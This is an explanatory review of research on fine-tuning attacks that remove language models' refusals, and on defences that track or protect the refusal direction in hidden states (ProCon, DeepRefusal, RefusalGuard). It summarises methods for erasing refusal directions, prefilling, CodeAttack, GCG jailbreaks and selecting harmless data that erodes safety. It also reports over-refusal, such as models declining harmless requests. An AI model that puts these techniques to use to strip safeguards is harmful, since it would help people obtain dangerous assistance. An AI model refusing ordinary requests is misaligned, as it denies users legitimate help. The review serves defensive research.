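# Fine-tuning attacks on a model's internal representations, and defences based on representation drift

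## Hidden states, fine-tuning and ways to measure change

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, then, in the alignment stage, trains it to refuse requests for harmful help, such as directions for making a weapon. Whether the model refuses depends on its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of its input on the way to an answer. A pattern in those numbers that encodes information, such as whether a request is harmful, is called a representation. Training the model further, known as fine-tuning, changes its hidden states and may weaken or remove its refusals. Researchers call fine-tuning that has this effect on refusals harmful fine-tuning, whether or not the training data looks harmful. They call the change in hidden states on the same inputs representation drift. Some attacks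 and many defences work directly on hidden states.

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning could undo a model's refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through the company's customer interface, for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data also weakened its refusals, though less. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but the problem remains unsolved. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, surveyed the field and reran representative attacks and defences under common conditions on models with one to four billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets). They found that defences built for one stage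 of the process rarely worked against attacks from another, and that benign samples could still damage the safety of instruction-tuned models.

### How a transformer computes its hidden states

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens, meaning words or fragments of words. Each token selects one row of an embedding matrix, a table with a row for every entry in the vocabulary, and that row is the token's first hidden state. The state then passes through a stack of layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation, each layer makes two additions to the state x of a token:

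- m = x + attention(x and the states of all earlier tokens)
- new x = m + feedforward(m)

The attention block moves information between tokens. It compares the current token's state with the state of each token up to that point, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted sum of transformed states to the current token's state. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original state.

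Each block adds to the hidden state without overwriting it, so the hidden state at any layer is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. If an early layer adds a signal that marks a request as harmful, later layers can use that signal and an observer can find it at many depths. A change that fine-tuning makes in an early layer carries through to later layers in the same way.

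Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate the whole space of hidden states, adjust the matrices that interact with it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single number in a hidden state, such as the 17th, therefore need not mean anything by itself. Researchers instead look for directions, which combine many numbers, so most methods in this field are geometrical.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by an unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The model samples the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

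*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. For a prompt of 500 tokens, such a model computes about 65.5 million hidden-state numbers before it generates its first token. Most studies reduce this amount by looking only at the last token of the prompt. Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so the last position is the only one with access to the entire prompt. A judgement that depends on the whole request therefore has to be available there by the time the answer starts.

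### Fine-tuning, LoRA and what safety training leaves in place

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts and the answers the model should give. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of −log p(answer | prompt) over all the examples. An answer with a probability of 1% under the model adds 4.6 to that sum (using natural logarithms), while one at 90% adds about 0.1, so reducing the sum makes the supplied answers more likely. Developers teach refusals partly this way, with harmful requests as the prompts and refusals as the answers, and partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer.

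The same formula can undo safety tuning if the trainer supplies harmful requests with compliant answers, and this apparently takes far less data. Qi and colleagues report that safety tuning uses thousands or millions of data points, while a hundred or fewer harmful examples largely removed its effect in Meta's Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which is expensive for a large model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual cheap alternative. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

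output = Wx + BAx

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the size of the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

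Fine-tuning that uses little compute can still be effective. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. LoRA did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets, provided it was applied to all the layers. It fell behind in some runs with large batches, even on a small dataset, and when a dataset held more information than the added matrices could store. A harmful dataset of a hundred examples is far below that limit. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed but changes the hidden states, because the term BAx enters the running total and every later layer works on the altered sum.

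A small amount of fine-tuning data can undo extensive safety training partly because of the objective used in that training. The objective makes refusals likely and has little further effect once they are, but it does not require the model to lose the knowledge needed for a harmful answer. Softmax also gives every token a probability above zero, so training can make a harmful continuation very unlikely but cannot rule it out.

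Experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning added only a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities, and the original behaviour returned once researchers removed it. They also cite findings that safety training mainly constrains the first few tokens of an answer and that refusal depends heavily on a single direction in hidden-state space, called the refusal direction.

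A simpler demonstration needs no access to the model's internals. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests in their plain wording. In the main benchmark, a judge that scored the substance of the answers counted no successes. When they sampled 100 answers to each request and kept the best, the same judge counted a harmful answer for half of the requests. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic, and choosing the best of 100 answers gives the judge 100 chances to make a mistake. Llama 2 is also an old model. Still, the result is consistent with the view that refusal suppresses a model's ability to answer harmful requests without removing it.

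### Three kinds of attacker

How much this helps an attacker depends on what the attacker can access. The first two rows of the table assume that a provider hosts the model and keeps its weights private.

| Attacker | Who can read the hidden states | Who controls later training |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who only writes prompts | The provider | The provider |
| A customer of a fine-tuning service | The provider | The provider runs it, on data that the customer chooses |
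| A holder of open weights | The holder | The holder |

A person who only writes prompts cannot change the model's weights. Much of the safety work before 2023 assumed that users could only write prompts, and Qi and colleagues argued that this work therefore did not cover fine-tuning.

In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data, and the provider trains the model and gives access to the result without handing over the weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, the only training setting they could control was the number of epochs, or passes through the data. The provider has more control and can screen the upload, mix in safety examples, monitor the hidden states during training, and test or repair the model before the customer uses it. Screening alone can miss harmful data that isn't explicitly toxic. Qi and colleagues wrote ten such examples, intended to make the model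 put obedience first, and fine-tuning on them also led both models they tested to comply with almost any harmful instruction.

Unlike the customer, a holder of open weights can read every hidden state and edit any weight. The holder also chooses the data, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the length of training, and can try again with other settings if an attempt fails. This makes it easy to run adaptive attacks, which are chosen or adjusted in response to the defence they face.

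This difference determines which defences are available. *Surgery* (2026) classifies defences by when they act. Alignment-stage defences harden the model before any user has access to it, fine-tuning-stage defences constrain the training or filter its data, and post-fine-tuning defences repair the damage afterwards. A service provider can use all three. The developer of an open-weight model can impose only the first, because it has no control over the model after the download. Alignment-stage defence is therefore the hardest of the three, and Li and colleagues describe such defences as sensitive to their own settings and less effective as the share of harmful data in the fine-tuning set grows.

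### Measuring how far a representation has moved

Researchers measure drift by running the same inputs through the model before and after training and comparing the hidden states at the same layer and token position. Here, h is the state before training and h′ is the state after training.

The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between h and h′, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their components. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it has no upper limit.

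Cosine similarity compares the directions of two hidden states and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product of the states (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries) divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the states point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Its inverse cosine is the angle between them.

An example with two-number states shows how L2 distance and cosine similarity differ. Suppose training moves a state from (3,4) to (4,3). The differences are 1 and −1, so the L2 distance is √2, or about 1.41. Both states have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Now suppose training moves (3,4) to (6,8) instead. The L2 distance is 5, more than three times as large, but the new state is the old one multiplied by 2, so the cosine is exactly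 1, the same as if the state had not changed.

| Change | L2 distance | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,4) to (4,3) | 1.41 | 0.96 | about 16° |
| (3,4) to (6,8) | 5 | 1 | 0° |

The two measures can therefore rank a pair of models in opposite order, so a claim that one defence permits less drift than another is incomplete without the measure used. The disagreement comes entirely from differences in the states' lengths, because among states of equal length a larger distance always means a smaller cosine.

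There is no general answer to whether a change in a hidden state's direction or its length matters more for behaviour. Modern transformers normalise the state before each block, which removes its overall scale, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. A block therefore works on the same normalised input whether it receives (3,4) or (6,8), which is a reason to prefer cosine as a measure. But the unnormalised state is still twice as long, so whatever the block adds to it is half as large by comparison. A change in length alone is therefore milder than its L2 distance suggests, but it still has some effect.

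Some studies compare directions rather than individual hidden states. A common way to obtain a direction is to subtract the average hidden state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. The angle between the directions before and after training shows whether the model still separates the two groups along the same line. This angle need not match how far the states themselves have drifted. Suppose the harmless average is at (1,0) and the harmful one is at (1,2), which gives the direction (0,2). If training shifts every state by 5 to the right, the direction stays the same despite the large drift. If training instead moves the harmless average to (0,1) and the harmful one to (2,1), each average moves only 1.41, but the direction becomes (2,0), a turn of 90 degrees.

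Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so intuition from two dimensions misleads when interpreting cosines. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016 above or below zero. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore far larger than chance would produce, even though it looks small.

None of these quantities measures what the model writes. The defence called Vaccine is based on a separate hypothesis, that drift causes the loss of refusals, and testing this hypothesis requires a second set of measures.

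### Measuring harm

Papers on harmful fine-tuning mostly report a harmful score, the percentage of a model's answers to harmful prompts that a moderation model (a classifier for unsafe text) judges unsafe. Li and colleagues use "harmful score" for the average of a graded moderation score, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. Papers on attacks report an attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests on which the attack obtains a harmful answer. Which answers count as harmful depends on the study's judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions.

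The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the results in three ways. One attack, which used translation into languages with little training data, succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only checked that no refusal phrase appeared. Its success rate was 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language model that graded the substance of the answers. With the language model as judge, the attack fell from first place among the eight to last. Of 50 final answers the researchers examined from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English. No judge was consistently the strictest. Another attack scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model.

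A success rate is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because many studies count a request as broken if any one answer passes. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 1% and 90 attempts, that probability is roughly 60%.

The grading instructions in the third procedure came from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, who built a benchmark of 313 harmful prompts and a judge to go with it. The judge decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, which the formula rescales to run from 0 to 1:

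score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. If an answer does not refuse and is rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness, those ratings are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25, and the answer scores their average, 0.5. An answer that complies but is nonsense also scores at or near 0.

Souly and colleagues compared their StrongREJECT judge with human ratings of how far the attack had worked in 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, matching refusal phrases overstated success by 0.484 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.012. Phrase matching also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. OpenAI's moderation interface understated success by 0.161, so harmful scores call for some caution, although other moderation models may have different errors. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that StrongREJECT did consistently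 well on two datasets, and attributed this to its treating refusal and answer quality separately. Ambiguous answers that stopped short of a refusal remained much harder to classify.

Answer quality belongs in the score because an attacker wants usable help, which requires a model that is both willing and able to answer. Attacks often make a model more willing to answer but less able to answer well. Souly and colleagues ran 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so any fall in its scores had to come from lost ability. The attacks that most increased compliance in safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. The same attacks also tended to lower the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o when applied to harmless exam questions.

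Those experiments dealt with prompts, but the point also applies to fine-tuning attacks and defences. If careless training leaves a model producing gibberish, it no longer refuses, and a phrase-matching judge will count the attack as successful. A defence that destroys the model's ability to write will get a low harmful score because the model can no longer write a coherent answer of any kind. Li and colleagues therefore measure accuracy on ordinary tasks as well as harm when they compare defences.

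## How the refusal direction is found, attacked and protected

Several attacks and defences start from the finding that one direction in a model's hidden states largely controls whether it refuses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Attackers could then target that direction, and defenders could try to protect it during training. Researchers still dispute whether protecting one direction is enough, because later studies found that the direction can move during training and that a model may have more than one.

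### Subtracting two averages

To find the direction, Arditi and colleagues used a method called difference-in-means, which requires only two sets of prompts. They ran each model on 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, recorded the hidden states at a given layer and token position, and averaged the states within each set. If μ is the average for the harmful requests and ν the average for the harmless ones, the candidate direction is

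r = μ − ν

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share on average, such as the format of a chat request, and keeps what differs. The length of r is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by its length gives a vector of length 1, written r̂. The dot product of r̂ with a hidden state is the state's projection, which measures how far the state extends along r̂. For example, if r̂ = (0,1), the state (3,4) has a projection of 4.

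Chat models wrap each request in a template, and the researchers used the template tokens after the request because their hidden states can reflect all of it. This gave one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position. A candidate may separate the two sets well but have no influence on refusal, so the researchers tested the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind. The chosen vector had to suppress refusals when they erased it, cause refusals when they added it, and otherwise change the model's behaviour as little as possible. Persona vectors, which represent character traits, are built in a similar way.

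### Erasing and adding the direction

Arditi and colleagues then tested each direction on new prompts. In one experiment, they erased it by removing the component along r̂ from the hidden states at every layer and token while the model ran. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refusals fell sharply after this change and the models gave unsafe answers. The researchers searched the answers for standard refusal phrases and used a moderation model, Llama Guard 2, to classify their content.

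In the opposite experiment, the researchers added r to the hidden states at the layer it came from and gave the models 100 harmless instructions, which the models tended to refuse. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Together, the two experiments show that the direction helps cause refusal rather than merely accompanying it. Erasing it stopped refusals. General damage to the model cannot be the only reason, because adding the direction produced fluent refusals of harmless requests.

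An attacker can also suppress the direction with a prompt, without access to the hidden states. Arditi and colleagues found that in Qwen 1.8B, a string of text that defeats refusals lowered the refusal signal on harmful requests to about the level of harmless ones, while random strings of the same length did not. This was a single string in a small model, but Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, have since used the refusal direction to guide an automated search for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals.

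Arditi and colleagues describe their work as more an existence proof than a careful study of how best to extract the refusal direction. They also say that the direction's meaning is unclear, and that it could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. Some evidence suggests that models represent harm and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work in which Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the request and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A defence that preserves only a model's ability to recognise harm might therefore fail to preserve refusals.

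### ProCon: holding projections steady

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) examined how fine-tuning by users affects the refusal direction. They trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B with LoRA for ten epochs on about 16,700 logical reasoning problems and general dialogues, none intended to be harmful. At several checkpoints, they recomputed the difference-in-means vector at the last prompt token in every layer and measured its cosine similarity with the vector from before training.

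The direction rotated in all three models. It moved most in the first epoch, then drifted gradually, and changed only slightly in the last five epochs. In the two Llama models the rotation tended to grow with depth. In Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers, though the deep layers also rotated strongly. Du and colleagues plot the angles but do not tabulate them. They suggest that high training loss at the start leads to large weight updates, which cause the early jump.

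Their defence, ProCon (short for projection constraint), adds a penalty to the usual training objective. Before training, the trainer records the projection of each answer token's hidden state onto the original refusal direction of each layer. During training, the penalty is the absolute difference between the current projection z and the recorded one z₀, summed over all layers and answer tokens:

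total loss = ordinary loss + α × Σ |z − z₀|

The setting α controls the strength of the constraint. If r̂ = (0,1) and a state starts at (3,4), training that moves the state to (3,2) reduces its projection onto r̂ from 4 to 2, so the penalty is 2. Moving it to (6,4) instead gives a penalty of 0, although the state moves further. The model can therefore learn the new task in any direction at right angles to r̂.

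The refusal direction can still rotate under ProCon's penalty. Suppose the harmless average is at (1,0) and the harmful one at (1,2), so that r is (0,2), and training shifts only the harmful average, to (3,2). Projections onto the original direction have not changed, so the penalty is 0, but the recomputed direction is (2,2), which is 45 degrees from the original. Ordinary training data also contains few harmful requests, so the penalty mostly acts on harmless ones. ProCon is therefore not guaranteed to limit rotation, but Du and colleagues found that it did in all three models, most clearly in the deeper layers.

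A light constraint (α of 0.1 or 0.2) generally kept the gains on the user's task but gave limited protection. A strong one (α of 1 or 2) protected refusals better but held back learning. Because the refusal direction moves most at the start of fine-tuning, Du and colleagues added a warm-up variant that applies the strong constraint for the first few epochs and then removes it. The Llama models needed about four warm-up epochs and Qwen2 about sixteen. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the data, so that the penalty also covered harmful requests, typically halved the number of warm-up epochs needed.

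The table shows the average attack success rate over six tests, two with plainly worded harmful requests and four with jailbreak prompts. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| ProCon, light constraint throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
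| ProCon with warm-up | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| ProCon with warm-up and safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Every version of ProCon in the table scored within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning on the reasoning task. Phrase matching is a weak test, but GPT-4o's harmfulness ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, were consistent with its results. On Llama 2, the average rating rose from 1.20 to 3.33 with ordinary fine-tuning, and only to 1.44 with the full version of ProCon.

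The safety examples explain part of the improvement. On Llama 2, they lowered the success rate to 35.3% on their own and to 12.9% when combined with ProCon. Du and colleagues do not report a result for the examples alone on Llama 3, where the examples made the largest difference. SWAT, an earlier defence from the same group, shifts more of the learning to parts of the model that matter less for safety. With SWAT and the same examples, the success rate on Llama 3 was 11.0%. ProCon's own contribution is therefore clearest on Llama 2.

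Du and colleagues also simulated a deliberate attack on Llama 2 by adding 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests, about 0.6% of the data. The success rate was 67.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The light constraint helped little, reducing it to 56.0%, while the rate was 39.8% with the warm-up and 15.2% with both the warm-up and safety examples. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about ProCon and chose the data to get around it. Like other fine-tuning-stage defences, ProCon works only where a provider runs the training.

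These results support the hypothesis that rotation of the refusal direction causes some of the loss of refusals, but they don't settle it, because the penalty restrains hidden states, and restraining them in any direction might preserve some of the original behaviour. Applying an equally strong penalty to randomly chosen directions would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such control. Du and colleagues did test the effect of constraining fewer layers. With the light version, the success rate on Llama 2 was 48.3% when only the last layer was constrained and 28.8% when all layers were. This comparison is relevant to Safety Bottleneck Regularization, a defence that anchors the final hidden states.

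### DeepRefusal: refusing without the direction

ProCon tries to keep the refusal direction intact. DeepRefusal, introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead trains the model to refuse even when the direction is missing. Xie and colleagues observed, as Arditi and colleagues had, that jailbreak prompts suppress the refusal direction. They reasoned that erasing the direction during training could imitate the worst case of this suppression without collecting jailbreak prompts.

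One defence fine-tunes the model with LoRA while erasing a single refusal direction from randomly selected hidden states. The direction is found before training, using the selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues, and kept fixed. At each training step, the program selects each layer with probability 0.5 and each token within a selected layer with probability 0.5, then erases the direction from the selected hidden states. The training target for a harmful request remains a refusal.

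With these settings, each token has a one-in-four chance of losing the refusal signal at each layer, so it loses the signal at about 8 of 32 layers on average. Each layer adds to a running total, so erasing the direction at one layer removes what earlier layers contributed along it, but later layers can add the signal again. The model can therefore reduce its training loss by producing the signal at many layers, or by using some other signal to refuse.

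Safety training tends to constrain mainly the first few tokens of an answer, a weakness DeepRefusal also addresses. Some of its training examples begin with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, so that the model learns to stop after it has begun to comply. The training set contains 2,000 harmful samples, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 samples meant to limit over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). One pass through the data took about 45 minutes on a single A100 GPU.

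The table gives attack success rates before and after DeepRefusal. In the first two rows, the researchers erase a refusal direction while the model answers. The direction comes either from the chat model before the defence or from the defended model. Prefilling supplies the opening of a harmful answer, CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task, and GCG searches automatically for a string to append to the request.

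| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing the earlier model's direction | 92.5% → 0.4% | 90.4% → 0.0% | 94.8% → 0.0% | 78.9% → 1.3% |
| Erasing the defended model's direction | 92.5% → 0.2% | 90.4% → 36.9% | not reported | 78.9% → 0.0% |
| Prefilling | 86.8% → 0.4% | 30.1% → 0.0% | 95.8% → 0.2% | 17.5% → 0.0% |
| CodeAttack | 87.1% → 0.2% | 49.0% → 0.0% | 86.5% → 73.5% | 89.6% → 0.0% |
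| GCG | 24% → 2% | 34% → 6% | 82% → 8% | 46% → 0% |

For Mistral, which answered 36.7% of harmful requests even without an attack, the earlier direction comes from a version with ordinary refusal training.

Most of these reductions are very large, but the defence had two clear failures. CodeAttack still succeeded in 73.5% of cases on Mistral. On Llama 2, erasing the old direction no longer worked at all, so testing only that direction would have made the defence look complete. But erasing a newly computed direction worked in 36.9% of cases, apparently because part of the model's refusal behaviour had moved to a new direction that the original method could find.

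The two parts of the design protect against different attacks. When Xie and colleagues kept the harmful openings but left out the random erasure, prefilling succeeded only 3.0% of the time on Llama 3, but erasing the direction still succeeded 77.7% of the time. When they kept the random erasure but left out the openings, prefilling succeeded 83.7% of the time and erasing the direction 0.0%. Both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time after ordinary refusal training on the same data, so the data alone does not explain the results.

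The strength of the defence depends heavily on the probability of erasure. On Llama 3, the attack on the defended model's refusal direction succeeded 73.5% of the time at a probability of 0.3 and 3.3% of the time at 0.5 (0.2% in the main results). Over-refusal also rose, from 20.0% with no erasure to 28.5% at a probability of 0.5 and 49.5% at 1. At the chosen setting, general knowledge barely changed, but the score on MT-bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Ordinary refusal training also lowered it, to 6.27.

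Xie and colleagues show that a model can learn to refuse without its original refusal direction. They placed fine-tuning attacks outside the scope of their paper, so their results don't show whether the new refusals survive further training on a customer's data.

### Whether refusal stays in one direction

If training can move refusal to a new direction, it might also spread it over several, which would make refusal harder to remove. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* by following two copies of Mistral 7B through 500 steps of training. One copy received ordinary supervised fine-tuning on conversations. The other also received R2D2, a form of adversarial training that keeps a pool of attack prompts, repeatedly updates them against the current model, and trains the model to refuse them.

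At five points in each run, Lan and colleagues computed difference-in-means vectors for a range of layers and token positions. They then measured how many directions the whole collection occupied. A standard decomposition splits the vectors into perpendicular directions, each with a share q of their total squared length, and the effective rank is

effective rank = exp(−Σ q log q)

The effective rank is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line and 2 if they divide equally between two perpendicular directions. A split of 95% to 5% gives about 1.22. In both runs, the effective rank stayed between 1.23 and 1.27, and a single direction always accounted for at least 95% of the total. By this measure, adversarial training did not spread refusal over more directions.

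The best layer for controlling refusal changed during training. Lan and colleagues looked for the vector that most affected refusal-related hidden states without much altering the model's output on safe prompts. Under R2D2, this vector was in layer 23 or 24 up to step 100, and in layer 0, the first layer, by step 250. Under ordinary fine-tuning, it was in an early layer by step 50. The vectors in late layers could still separate harmful from safe prompts, but they had become less suitable for controlling refusal.

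The model's behaviour changed over the same period. In the table, the replayed attacks are a fixed set of GCG prompts, and the regenerated attacks are new GCG prompts made for each checkpoint.

| Step | R2D2: replayed attacks | R2D2: regenerated attacks | R2D2: safe prompts refused | Ordinary fine-tuning: replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 0% | not tested | 100% | 57.0% |
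| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 58.8% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 57.8% |

The model's scores were perfect at step 50 because it refused everything. In a separate check with 60 ordinary requests, it gave no helpful answers. Attacks began to succeed as the model became useful again, and testing with replayed prompts greatly underestimated how often. At step 250, the regenerated attacks succeeded about twelve times as often as the replayed ones.

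Lan and colleagues also found that by step 500 the leading directions had rotated by as much as 53 degrees under ordinary fine-tuning and 43 degrees under R2D2, each relative to an early checkpoint of the same run. They conclude that the amount of drift cannot explain robustness, because the model that drifted more was less robust. This rules out the idea that more rotation makes a model safer. It doesn't contradict ProCon's assumption that rotation makes a model less safe, but it doesn't support it either, because the model in the ordinary run had little safety to lose, with attacks already succeeding 64% of the time at the start.

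One result conflicts more directly with Arditi and colleagues' finding that erasing the direction stops refusals. When Lan and colleagues erased the selected direction from the R2D2 model at step 500, the model refused more. The success rate of the replayed attacks fell from 25.0% to 0.3%, and refusals of safe prompts rose from 22.8% to 36.4%. However, Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer, while Lan and colleagues erased it only at the selected layer, which by then was layer 0. Changing the states so early may distort the model's representation of the prompt, and a model trained on strange attack strings may refuse anything that looks odd. This explanation is speculative, though the model's answers to ordinary requests did become less helpful after the erasure.

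A low effective rank is also compatible with several refusal directions. Difference-in-means produces one vector for each layer and position, so it cannot reveal a second direction in the same place. The rank calculation also uses the vectors at their original lengths, so longer vectors have more weight. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient-based optimisation instead and found "concept cones", families of directions that can each control refusal.

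In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals of hate speech and criminal requests, as well as replies to questions that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Adding any one of the 11 still made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced, such as moral objections or expressions of confusion.

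To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a small number of more interpretable features. They found a core of features shared by the different kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to one or a few kinds. The erasure results partly supported this account. Erasing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together removed between 70% and 87% of refusals in a mixed test across three models, far more than erasing most of the individual directions did. Erasing the general safety direction removed only 2% to 14% in that test, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that doing so nearly eliminated safety refusals.

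A common core would explain why a defence built around one direction can protect against attacks on others. Xie and colleagues tested this protection on Llama 3, using directions constructed according to the cone account. Attacks that erased a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one succeeded 90.6% of the time on the original model and never on the DeepRefusal model. For a direction chosen to act independently, the success rate fell from 46.8% to zero. The test covered no other models, including Llama 2, where DeepRefusal had been weakest.

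Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect a small set of refusal directions in each layer during fine-tuning. They extract these directions from the original model and penalise any part of a learned change that falls within the space the directions span. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples, attacks succeeded 69% to 75% of the time on three benchmarks with LoRA, and no more than 2% of the time with RefusalGuard. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was lower with RefusalGuard (67%) than with LoRA (76%). Asif and Amiri did not compare their method with ProCon, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from protecting several directions instead of one.

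ProCon and RefusalGuard both take their directions from the model before fine-tuning, so guarding more directions does not by itself solve the problem of relocation. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift the layer and token position at which the refusal direction appears. The original direction can still be useful after fine-tuning. In a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical data, reinforcing it at the new layer reduced the success of GCG by 87%. But the DeepRefusal results on Llama 2 show that an old direction is not a reliable test of safety. A provider that relies on one direction would need to recompute it after fine-tuning and test the resulting model with attacks made for that model.

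## Harmless training data selected by its hidden states

ProCon and RefusalGuard limit what a model can learn during fine-tuning. A provider could instead remove the training examples that most damage the model's safety. Openly harmful examples are fairly easy to find, but ordinary instruction data also weakens refusals, and its wording does not show which examples are responsible. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) searched for those examples using two scores, one computed from a model's hidden states and the other from its gradients. Each score identified small sets of harmless examples that greatly damaged safety, and other researchers have since used similar scores to filter training data.

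### Representation matching and gradient matching

Both methods start from a few harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complies. He et al. used ten pairs, all about illegal activities.

Representation matching is a way to find harmless examples that resemble these ten harmful ones. The researchers ran each request and its answer through the model and kept the final hidden state of the answer's last token. They then selected the harmless examples whose states had the highest cosine similarity to those of the harmful ones. They assumed that examples with similar hidden states would change the model in similar ways during training.

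Gradient matching estimates that change directly. An example's gradient, g, lists how the training loss on that example varies with each weight, and a training step moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. If the step uses a harmless example z and a learning rate η, the loss on a harmful example z′ falls by approximately

η × g(z) · g(z′)

A positive dot product therefore means that training on the harmless example also makes the harmful answer more likely. He and colleagues scaled the gradients to the same length, because the ranking otherwise favoured short examples. They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether the model is refusing.

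They also added a second reference point, the average gradient for the same harmful requests paired with refusals:

score = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

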